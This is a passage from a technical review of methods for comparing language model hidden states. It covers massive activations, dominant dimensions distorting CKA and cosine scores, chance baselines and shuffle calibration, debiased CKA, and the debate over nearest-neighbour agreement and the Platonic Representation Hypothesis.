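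These manipulations were deliberate, and the paper acknowledges that some of them may not occur in many applications. It advises the most caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was trained, as is usually the case when they compare downloaded language models.

### Massive activations in language models

Language models produce extreme values without anyone manipulating them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a number in a hidden state a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. Such values appear in a few fixed dimensions and on certain kinds of token:

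| Model | Largest value | Median | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | the first token, and the first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | the first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | the first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

The full stop matters most for comparing truth directions because researchers usually take activations from the last token. In a single-sentence statement such as "The city of Paris is in France.", that token is also the first full stop, which is one of the few tokens that have massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

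Massive activations are nearly constant from text to text, so centring removes most of their effect on CKA, but what remains can still be large. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while ordinary activations had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. If the value at the full stop varies as much, that one dimension has a variance of about 20,000. All the ordinary dimensions together have a variance of at most about 1,500, and truth can account for only part of that. The risk that one dimension dominates CKA is much smaller in LLaMA2-13B, where the largest value had a standard deviation of only 15 and appeared only on the first token.

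Models differ widely in how extreme their activations are. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) measured hidden states at selected words in sentences and found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few principal components accounted for 90% or even 95% of the variance, which was not the case in the Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 models. Where the variance is this concentrated, k in the formula above is close to 1, so CKA is least sensitive to truth. The truth directions that Poulis and colleagues found to work for both affirmative and negated statements were also in middle layers.

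Some of Gemma 3's activations are too large for float16, a common number format that turns values above about 65,500 into infinities. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had to use a format with a wider range in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Storing Gemma 3's hidden states in float16 could therefore make a similarity score meaningless. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

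Owen and colleagues also tested what these values do by setting them to zero. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7 to more than 18,000 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 6.4 to 7.1 in Gemma-2-9B. Replacing the values with their average made almost no difference in either model. Llama-3.2-3B therefore depends on the values being present but hardly on how they vary between texts, and only that variation affects CKA.

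According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's massive activation in Qwen3-4B arises at a single layer, and later layers carry it onward. Two layers at similar relative depths can therefore give very different scores if one is before this jump and the other after. Massive activations are also hard to prevent by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a protected channel alongside the usual hidden state, and training recreated the outlier in that second channel.

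### How dominant dimensions distort comparisons

Cosine similarity is especially vulnerable because researchers usually compute it without centring. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine between random words. In two late layers of XLNet, an older language model, a single dimension contributed at least 99%. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity, which they call rogue dimensions, were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. The values of these rogue dimensions correlated strongly with punctuation and a word's position in the text.

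A study from October 2026 shows how this can distort comparisons of directions. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, examined how six models represent negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they subtracted the average hidden state of affirmative sentences from that of negated ones. They then compared the four directions within each model, before and after setting its largest dimension to zero:

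| Model | Average cosine between languages | After zeroing one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Before the correction, the two larger Gemma models seemed to represent negation almost identically in all four languages, unlike the other models. After the correction, all six models had similar scores. If one dimension accounts for a share m of the squared length of each of two directions, with the same sign in both, and the remaining dimensions have a cosine of c, then the overall cosine is m + (1 − m)c. In Gemma-3-4B, the dimension accounted for between 85.5% and 92.6% of the squared length. With m = 0.89 and c = 0.643, the formula gives 0.961, almost exactly the uncorrected score.

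The dimension had almost no effect on steering. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the directions and restored their original length, the rate at which they could add or remove negation in translations changed by less than one percentage point on average. Anyone comparing truth directions by cosine should make the same check, even within one model.

Dominant dimensions can also make two models look less similar. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared small sets of related and synonymous concepts. Averaging over all tokens gave almost any two words a cosine of about 1.000, because the first token dominated the average. Excluding that token solved this problem, but the comparison between Qwen2-0.5B and Google's FLAN-T5 still gave strange results in the middle layers:

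| Metric | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| mKNN | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA of the trained models to a few very large dimensions. This is plausible, because if two models have unrelated dominant directions, their CKA is close to 0 whatever else they share. The high score of the untrained models is less informative, because the study used at most 48 concepts, and with so few, random noise of the same widths as these models would have a CKA of about 0.95. The result is therefore good evidence that CKA can miss shared structure, but it does little to show that training makes these models less alike.

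### Comparing the order of distances

One way to reduce the influence of extreme values is to ignore the size of the distances and keep only their order. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes two metrics that do this. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of triplets for which text A is closer to text B than to text C in both models or in neither. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) is the share of quadruplets for which A and B are closer together than C and D in both models or in neither. Unrelated models score about 0.5 on both metrics.

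One test of robustness to outliers compared a set of points with a copy in which 2% of the points had moved in random directions. The test used 1,000 artificial points in 50 dimensions and 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer, but no language models. As the moved points got further away, CKA, CKNNA and mKNN all fell to nearly zero, while TSI and QSI remained high. TSI had to remain high because, when 980 of 1,000 points stay in place, 94.1% of all triplets contain only unmoved points.

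mKNN collapsed because the implementation ranked neighbours by raw inner product, which grows with a point's distance from the origin. A very distant point therefore becomes a top neighbour of every point with which it has a positive inner product. With 20 points moved in random directions, about ten will have a positive inner product with any given point. Since k was 10, these fill nearly the whole neighbour list and displace the true neighbours. When Soares and colleagues ranked by ordinary distance instead, mKNN and CKNNA stayed close to 1, as expected if moving a point affects only the few texts that gain or lose it as a neighbour.

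This failure probably doesn't apply to the version of mKNN that Koepke and colleagues describe, which first scales every hidden state to length 1, so a distant point has no advantage. However, this scaling does not remove a dominant dimension, which can still determine the cosines between all the texts.

TSI has a similar limit. It is robust to a few extreme texts, but a dominant direction affects every text. If two models separate two topics widely, they will agree on every triplet where texts B and C belong to different topics, which is about half of all triplets. Even if the models' arrangements within each topic were unrelated, TSI would be about 0.75. TSI also gives truth no special weight. In the Paris example, it is 0.67 both for models A and B, which differ on truth, and for models A and C, which match on it.

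TSI at least takes little compute to estimate. About 18,500 random triplets are enough to get within 0.01 of the exact value with 95% confidence, however many texts there are.

### What the remedies discard

Two simple checks show whether one text or direction may be dominating a score. The first is to find the largest share of the total squared length, after centring, that any single text contributes. In the example with 1,000 texts, the outlier contributed about 91%. The second is to find the largest share of the variance that any one dimension or principal component contributes. If either share is high, researchers should recompute the score without that text or direction and report both scores.

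What to do next depends on the cause, and each remedy discards something. The Paris models make the differences clear:

| Score | A and B: truth differs | A and C: truth matches | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.988 | 0.22 | nothing beyond the averages |
| CKA without each model's largest dimension | 0 | 0 | whatever that dimension encodes |
| CKA after standardising | 0.50 | 1.00 | differences in scale between dimensions |
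| CKA after whitening | 0.50 | 1.00 | all differences in variance |
| TSI | 0.67 | 0.67 | the size of the distances |

Excluding the first token from averages loses little information about the text, because that token's massive activations contain almost none. If the full stop is the problem, researchers can use the last word instead, but they need to check that truth probes still work on that word.

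Dropping the largest dimension is riskier. It encodes polarity in model A but truth in model C, so removing it from both makes the models look unrelated even though they agree about truth. Nguyen and colleagues were justified in dropping theirs because they had checked that it did not affect steering.

Standardising divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary equally. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend it, and in their tests it brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. It works well when an outlier occupies a single dimension, as massive activations do, but it makes CKA depend on the choice of axes. For example, rotating model A by 45 degrees gives both coordinates the same variance, so standardising still leaves polarity with nine times as much variance as truth. Standardising also amplifies dimensions that contain little except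 noise.

Whitening avoids the dependence on axes by giving every direction equal variance, but it turns CKA into mean squared CCA, with the same drawbacks. Separately, whitening can help when mapping a probe from one model to another.

A more robust metric is not necessarily better at comparing language models. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, replace the Gram matrix with a table of each item's nearest neighbours, in which every row has the same total weight. This limits the influence of a lone outlier, and their metric stayed high when they moved one of two clusters away from the other. On the ReSi benchmark it ranked best for vision, but ordinary kernel CKA was clearly best for language. The language models tested were BERT and its smaller variant ALBERT, so the ranking may not hold for newer models with massive activations.

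## Setting a chance baseline

Two models with nothing in common can get a high similarity score even when no outlier or dominant direction distorts the comparison. A metric's chance baseline is the score it gives such models. For CKA, this baseline depends on the number of texts and the number of directions the models' hidden states use, so interpreting a raw CKA of 0.80 requires knowing both.

### Why unrelated activations do not score zero

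Suppose two models' activation matrices contain only independent random noise, with a variance of 1 in each of the d dimensions. A text's inner product with itself is a sum of d squares, or about d. Its inner product with another text is a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its size is typically about √d.

When CKA multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry, the products away from the diagonal have random signs and their sum is small. The n diagonal entries are all about d in both models, so they contribute nd². Pairing a model with itself gives the same nd² plus about n² off-diagonal squares of size d, or n²d. The score is therefore

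CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

For d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, this is 4,096 / 5,120 = 0.80, even though the two models' representations have nothing in common except that each text is similar to itself.

Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the baseline. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the two models' texts:

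average CKA = √(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

Here D_A and D_B are the two models' participation ratios, the effective number of directions in which each model's hidden states vary. Noise with a width of 4,096 has a participation ratio of about 818 on 1,024 texts, which again gives 0.80. If both models had a participation ratio of 25, the baseline would be 0.02. Linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, so statisticians have long known about this effect. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) warns that unrelated data get high RV values when the sample is small and the data have many dimensions.

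CCA has a worse problem. The score is usually 1 once both models have at least n − 1 dimensions, because their columns can then fit any pattern across the texts. For narrower models of equal width, the mean squared CCA of unrelated noise is d / (n − 1), which is about 0.5 when there are twice as many texts as dimensions.

The baseline of mKNN doesn't depend on width. Each text has n − 1 possible neighbours, and in an unrelated model its k nearest neighbours are a random set of these. Each neighbour in the first model therefore has a k / (n − 1) chance of being a neighbour in the second. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01. The agreement of 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported between language and vision models is about sixteen times this baseline, even though it looks low on a scale that runs to 1.

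These are the baselines for noise with a width of 4,096:

| Texts | CKA | Mean squared CCA | mKNN (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

A high baseline also hides differences between models that have something in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić analysed noise in which each pair of hidden states has a part they share and a part unique to each. They proved that with a fixed number of texts, CKA approaches 1 as the width d grows, however weak the relation. If CKA would be c with unlimited texts, on n texts it is about (cn + d) / (n + d). At the width and number of texts used above, a true value of 0.25 appears as 0.85, only 0.05 more than two unrelated models would get.

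Gröger and colleagues also simulated the baselines of other metrics. Procrustes similarity rises with width, as CKA does. RSA stays near zero because it correlates two lists of distances, and the correlation between unrelated lists averages zero. Their version of SVCCA, which first reduces both models to the same small number of directions, hardly changes with width.

### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

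Scores are also inflated when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Chance scores vary between pairs of layers, so the highest is above the average. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so deeper models have more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

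Gröger and colleagues prove that if chance scores have an average of μ and a spread of σ, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most about μ + 3σ√(log M). If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,024 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 6,400 about 3.7. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real gap is smaller, but it still grows as models get deeper.

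This kind of luck adds little when there are many texts. According to Shi and colleagues, chance scores on a baseline-corrected version of CKA have a standard deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))), where n is the number of texts. For 1,024 texts that is 0.0014, so even the best of 6,400 independent pairs would gain only about 0.005. With 100 texts, the gain would be about ten times as large.

Differences between layers can matter more. Under ordinary CKA, layers that spread their variance over more directions have higher baselines, and a model with more layers is more likely to contain one with a very high baseline. Deeper models also tend to be wider, which raises the baselines further.

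### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Researchers can measure the baseline directly on their own activations by breaking the link between the two models' texts. Gröger and colleagues do so as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score for the two activation matrices as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that row 17 no longer belongs to the same text in both models, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
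3. Sort the shuffled scores together with the original one and find the critical value τ, which cuts off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order.
4. Rescale the original score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace any negative result with 0.

A calibrated score of 0 then means the similarity is no greater than chance could easily produce, and a perfect score is still 1. In the noise example, τ is very close to 0.80, so a raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is the value that unlimited texts would give.

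The procedure also gives a p-value, which is the share of scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. With 200 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

Shuffling whole rows preserves each model's geometry, including its participation ratio, and changes only which texts are paired between the models. Shuffling the entries of the Gram matrix individually would destroy that geometry and give a different baseline.

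The four Paris statements show why the number of texts matters. There are only 24 ways to order four rows, so we can try them all. Four of the orders give a CKA of 1.00 between models A and B, four give 0.988, and the other sixteen give 0.22 or less. The average is 0.41. A third of the orders score at least as high as the correct one, so its score of 0.988 is not significant. A perfect score wouldn't be significant either, because four of the 24 orders reach it.

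When researchers report the maximum over layers, they need to calibrate the maximum itself. They shuffle the texts once, apply that order to every layer of the second model, recompute the scores for all layer pairs and record the highest. They repeat this to get a set of chance maxima, from which they take the critical value. The order must be the same for every layer because the layers of one model resemble each other, so their chance scores tend to rise and fall together. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum gave a result that still grew with the number of layers.

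### Re-testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues applied this procedure to the best-known evidence for convergence. They used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. For each metric they took the highest score over all layer pairs, then measured how strongly it correlated with the language models' capability ranking:

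| Metric | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Kernel CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN (k = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA (k = 10) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Much of the trend disappeared for metrics that depend on all the distances, but it remained for those based on neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall geometry. They found the same pattern when comparing language models with video models.

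The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the 204 pairs because calibrating that metric takes more computation. On those 48 pairs, the correlation for linear CKA fell from 0.92 to 0.31, a larger drop than on the full set, so the choice of vision models affects these numbers considerably.

After calibration, all 204 pairs remained significantly similar on both CKA and mKNN, but the evidence that CKA rises with capability was weaker.

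Kernel CKA with a very narrow kernel gave the clearest case of a meaningless raw score. The score was close to 1.0 for the image and language models but about zero after calibration. A very narrow kernel treats every item as similar only to itself, so nearly all models produce the same similarity table.

Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about CKA. They calculated how its maximum over layers changes with the size of the language model in four families, using the same images and vision models:

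| Family | Trend before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

They attribute the reversals to the calibration itself. The critical value for a maximum depends on the highest baseline of any layer pair, even if a different pair has the highest actual score. Suppose the best pair scores 0.30 with a baseline of 0.05, and another pair has a baseline of 0.25. Calibrating the best pair alone would give about 0.26, but calibrating the maximum gives about 0.07. If the highest baseline grows faster with model size than the highest score, the calibrated maximum can fall even though the models have become more alike.

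When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers at a fixed depth, halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. But this result also depends on how they prepared the data. When they clipped extreme values and scaled every hidden state to length 1, as Huh and colleagues had done, the trend halfway through the BLOOMZ models was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without the clipping, it was −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for mKNN. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend.

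Gröger and colleagues have shown that a rising raw CKA is poor evidence of convergence. The overall geometry may still converge, and Shi and colleagues reasonably regard that question as open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a trend beyond local neighbourhoods that survives calibration, though Shi and colleagues attribute most of it to nearest neighbours. When comparing two particular models, the safest choice is to fix the layers in advance and calibrate that one pair.

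### Debiased CKA

CKA's baseline comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, so another solution is to remove them. Debiased CKA sets every text's inner product with itself to zero and then centres the matrix with a formula that allows for the missing entries. An off-diagonal entry a_ij becomes

a_ij − (sum of row i) / (n − 2) − (sum of column j) / (n − 2) + (sum of all entries) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

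and the diagonal stays at zero. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary CKA. The average score after random re-pairing is then exactly 0 for any width, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested CKA on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 rows. One matrix had 1,024 columns, and they increased the other from 10 columns to 250,000. An approximation they cite implies that ordinary CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Debiased CKA stayed at zero in their test.

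They also compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 images. Shuffling the scans barely lowered ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the unshuffled ones, mainly in the brain areas that process images first. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, debiased CKA showed no similarity, while ordinary CKA was still positive.

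Ordinary CKA gave different scores for shuffled brain scans and random noise of the same size. Murphy and colleagues suggest that CKA responds partly to a general structure in brain data. There is a simpler explanation based on the formula of Shi and colleagues, in which the average shuffled score depends only on the number of images and the participation ratios, which measure how many directions the data effectively varies along. Real brain activity varies along fewer effective directions than noise does. A baseline computed from artificial noise can therefore be far too high, and researchers should shuffle the real activations instead.

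In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, debiased CKA and calibrated CKA gave almost the same results. Debiased CKA is quicker because it needs no shuffling, but the debiasing works only for CKA, and a maximum over layers still needs calibration. On the 204 pairs of real models, the correlation Gröger and colleagues found for debiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. This is hard to explain, since debiased CKA already has a baseline of zero. In the four families that Shi and colleagues tested, calibration changed the trend for debiased CKA by no more than 0.06.

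Debiasing also helps with one kind of outlier that shuffling doesn't catch. In the earlier example, 1,000 unrelated hidden states had a CKA of 0.98 because one text had a very long hidden state in both models. Shuffling almost always pairs these two outliers with other texts, so the baseline is about 0.001 and the score of 0.98 looks highly significant. Debiased CKA is close to zero because it leaves out each hidden state's inner product with itself, which was the source of the high score. But if two texts had long hidden states that pointed in the same direction as each other in both models, debiased CKA would be high too.

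### Measuring only some of the neurons

Sampling too few neurons can lower CKA, whereas using too few texts raises it. Neuroscientists can record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain area, and Kang and colleagues show that this makes CKA and CCA underestimate the similarity between the whole populations. With few neurons, the main directions of variation in the sample no longer match those of the population. As the sample shrinks, the weaker directions mix together first.

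Their correction assumes that the population's variances decline according to a power law, estimates how fast they decline, and then infers the overlap between the two populations. It can recover only the strongest directions, because the sample contains too little information about the rest. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator that corrects for limited stimuli and limited neurons together.

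Researchers comparing language models rarely need these corrections, because they can read every dimension of a hidden state. They might still need them if they keep only a random subset of dimensions to save memory.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Some studies use untrained networks with random weights as their baseline, which tests whether the relation between two models' representations comes from training. Shuffling only tests whether the models treat the same text in related ways at all. Untrained models can pass the shuffling test because their hidden states reflect the wording of the texts.

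Gröger and colleagues fed the same random noise into unrelated random networks and got calibrated CKA scores of zero. But the noise had no structure that both networks could preserve, unlike real sentences, which share words and differ in length.

Results with untrained networks vary widely. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on two different datasets had similar early layers but were much less similar to untrained networks. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained image encoders were 30 to 100 times more similar to each other than their untrained versions were. But when Cárdenas Piepereit compared the language models Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA was far higher between the untrained versions than between the trained ones.

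Part of this disagreement may come from comparing raw scores. Training can concentrate a model's variance in a few directions, which lowers its participation ratio and therefore its CKA baseline. An untrained pair of models could then have a higher raw score than a trained pair without being more similar. Researchers should calibrate both pairs' scores by shuffling before comparing them.

Cárdenas Piepereit's results also suggest that a high CKA between untrained models can mean little. In trained models, related concepts had closer hidden states than unrelated ones. This pattern appeared in none of 20 tests on the untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, even though the CKA between them was high.

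### What a score above chance establishes

A score above the baseline shows that two models represent these texts in related ways, but the relation may not involve truth. Suppose we extend the Paris example to 1,000 statements about 250 cities, with the same four hidden states for each city. Models A and B still have a CKA of 0.988, but the average after shuffling falls to about 0.001. The result is as significant as the test allows, yet it comes entirely from the distinction between affirmative and negated statements, and Model B still has no linear truth direction.

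With this many texts, statistical significance is also very easy to reach, and all 204 pairs of language and vision models reached it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses the same kind of control for language models trained separately on different languages, comparing CKA on translated sentences with CKA on shuffled ones. The difference shows that the models respond to something the translations have in common, which could equally be their topic or their exact meaning.

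A full shuffle breaks every link between the texts, including topic, length, wording and truth. A test for truth needs a baseline that keeps the other links, for example by shuffling only within groups of statements that share a topic and sentence form.

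## Interpreting nearest-neighbour agreement

Most of the current evidence for convergence comes from mKNN, the average share of a text's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. One practical advantage of mKNN is that its chance level doesn't depend on the models' widths. It also shows the clearest trend. When Huh and colleagues restricted a CKA-like score to fewer and fewer neighbours, the score rose more strongly with the capability of language models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the trend in mKNN remained after calibration, while much of the trend in CKA disappeared. What this implies about truth depends on why two texts become neighbours, which depends partly on how researchers set up the metric.

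### The settings behind a score

An mKNN score depends on k, the distance function and the search set, which is the set of items from which neighbours are chosen. Koepke and colleagues compared the language model OpenLLaMA-3B with the vision model DINOv2 on the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images that Huh and colleagues used. The score was 0.135 for k = 10 and 0.058 for k = 1.

When hidden states differ in length, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest neighbours. For example, if the candidates are (10, 0) and (1, 1), the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) is (10, 0) by cosine similarity but (1, 1) by Euclidean distance. After scaling every hidden state to length 1, the two measures give the same neighbours, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

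Nearest-neighbour agreement also depends on which tokens are used. Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's hidden states over all the tokens of a caption, because the last token alone showed no strong agreement with the vision models. This matters particularly for truth because truth probes usually use the last token, so the best-known mKNN results describe different hidden states from those in which researchers have found truth directions.

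### From a thousand items to millions

In a small search set, a text's nearest neighbour may have little to do with it, because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the 1,024 items as queries and enlarging the search set, first to a million Wikipedia images and then to 15 million images from the web. With a million items, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour in OpenLLaMA-3B rose from 0.502 to 0.757.

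Agreement between the language and vision models fell as the neighbours became closer matches. With 15 million items, mKNN was 0.008 for k = 10 and 0.001 for k = 1. These scores are still thousands of times the chance level, but the models share almost none of their close neighbours. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Replacing the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not stop the decline.

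On 1,024 items, more capable language models clearly agreed more with DINOv2. On a million items, this trend disappeared for k = 10 but returned when k was 10,000, or 1% of the search set. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original result reflects agreement about broad categories.

To check whether the trend continued in newer models, they also fitted a line to the 19 older language models and used it to predict the scores of 36 recent ones, still on 1,024 items. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, its predictions were worse than guessing the recent models' average score for every model (R² between −0.58 and −1.75, where 0 is as good as guessing the average). With two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued (R² of 0.30 and 0.49).

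Agreement does not always collapse as the search set grows. For OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B, mKNN at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at every size of search set. The collapse seen between models of different kinds therefore does not count against convergence among language models. However, these two models come from the same family, so this result is weak evidence about models with different training data.

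### When items do not come in pairs

Each Wikipedia image has one caption, but many images fit the same caption. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of having several matches, using a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt. As they added these images, mKNN for k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. In the reverse test, with 11 generated captions for each real image, mKNN fell from 0.110 to 0.008. CKA hardly changed, staying between 0.63 and 0.66 in the first test and between 0.47 and 0.50 in the second.

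The drop occurs because an image's closest neighbours are now other images of the same prompt, while the prompt's closest neighbours are different prompts. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the metric, and the stable CKA scores support this view. The problem does not arise when two language models read the same texts, but it could if each model reads its own generated text, or if one reads several translations of each sentence the other reads.

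### The dispute over what converges

Five papers have drawn different conclusions from largely the same 1,024 captioned images:

| Study | What vision and language models increasingly share |
|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | a single statistical model of reality |
| *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* | close neighbours, but not distances |
| Koepke and colleagues | broad categories, but not fine distinctions |
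| You and colleagues | neighbours and larger-scale links, but much less in distances |
| Shi and colleagues | neighbours at the scale tested; the overall geometry is an open question |

None of these researchers disputes that the models share more neighbours than expected by chance on this dataset. One disagreement is about whether ten neighbours out of 1,024 count as "local". *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues) treats them as local and contrasts them with the overall geometry. Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbourhoods of this size are coarse, so neighbour-based and global metrics may both be detecting the same shared categories.

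Their own results only partly support the idea that the models share just coarse structure. On ImageNet, a large set of images sorted into classes, the correlation between the two models' distances was highest (0.75) when they kept only each model's three largest directions of variation, and fell to 0.55 with all directions, which fits this idea. But agreement between language and vision models was 51–58% of the agreement among vision models over all images, and 77–85% within single classes. If the models shared only categories, we would expect the within-class percentages to be lower, although they also depend on how well vision models agree with one another within a class.

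Shi and colleagues argue that the collapse on large search sets is at least partly due to the change of scale. With k fixed, the metric compares the models over shorter distances as the search set grows. At k = 10, median mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images. Each doubling of the set reduced the score by about a third for these pairs, by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. Chance agreement halves with each doubling. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other when k was the same share of the set.

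Shi and Koepke largely agree on the measurements. Both find that scores stay stable when k grows with the search set, and that the size of the decline depends on the pair of models. They disagree about whether agreement at fine scales is necessary for convergence. Koepke and colleagues have a good argument that it is, because identical representations would agree at every scale. But their result doesn't rule out that models are slowly becoming more alike at the coarse scale.

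You and colleagues object to the contrast between local and global agreement because mKNN and CKA differ in more than scale. mKNN compares which items are related, while CKA compares numerical similarities. Their large-scale counterpart to mKNN is the overlap between the models' minimum spanning trees (the shortest sets of links that connect all the items). This overlap rose with capability much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across 204 model pairs.

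This correlation is less informative than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their measurements, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. The trees usually also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but no trend with model size was established. The evidence that models converge beyond close neighbours is therefore weak.

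You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances as well. Each shared neighbour or link counts for

exp(−|ln(a / b)| / τ)

where a and b are its rescaled distances in the two models, and a smaller τ is stricter. The table shows how much of the original, calibrated score remained, beside the weight of a neighbour whose distances differ by 10%:

| τ | Weight for a 10% difference | mKNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
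|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Agreement appears to collapse in the last row because at that setting even a 10% difference counts as almost complete disagreement. The first two rows are roughly what one would get if shared neighbours had distances within 10 or 15% of each other. More importantly, the trend with capability flattened as the requirement became stricter. Scale mattered mainly at the strictest setting (τ = 0.0001), where 89.7% of model pairs still had significant agreement on neighbours but only 40.2% on trees.

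The models order distances differently, so differences in how they stretch those distances can't alone reconcile these results. Shi and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's squared distances from the other's. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy.

### Which neighbours should agree in theory

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why neighbours agree. They assume that text has a hierarchy, in which abstract levels are common to all languages and surface levels, such as vocabulary, are specific to each. They built pairs of artificial languages with this structure and worked out the best way to predict the next word. This method first infers the abstract levels from the words so far, then works back down to a particular word. The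 shared levels are therefore most prominent in the middle layers, where neighbours should agree most.

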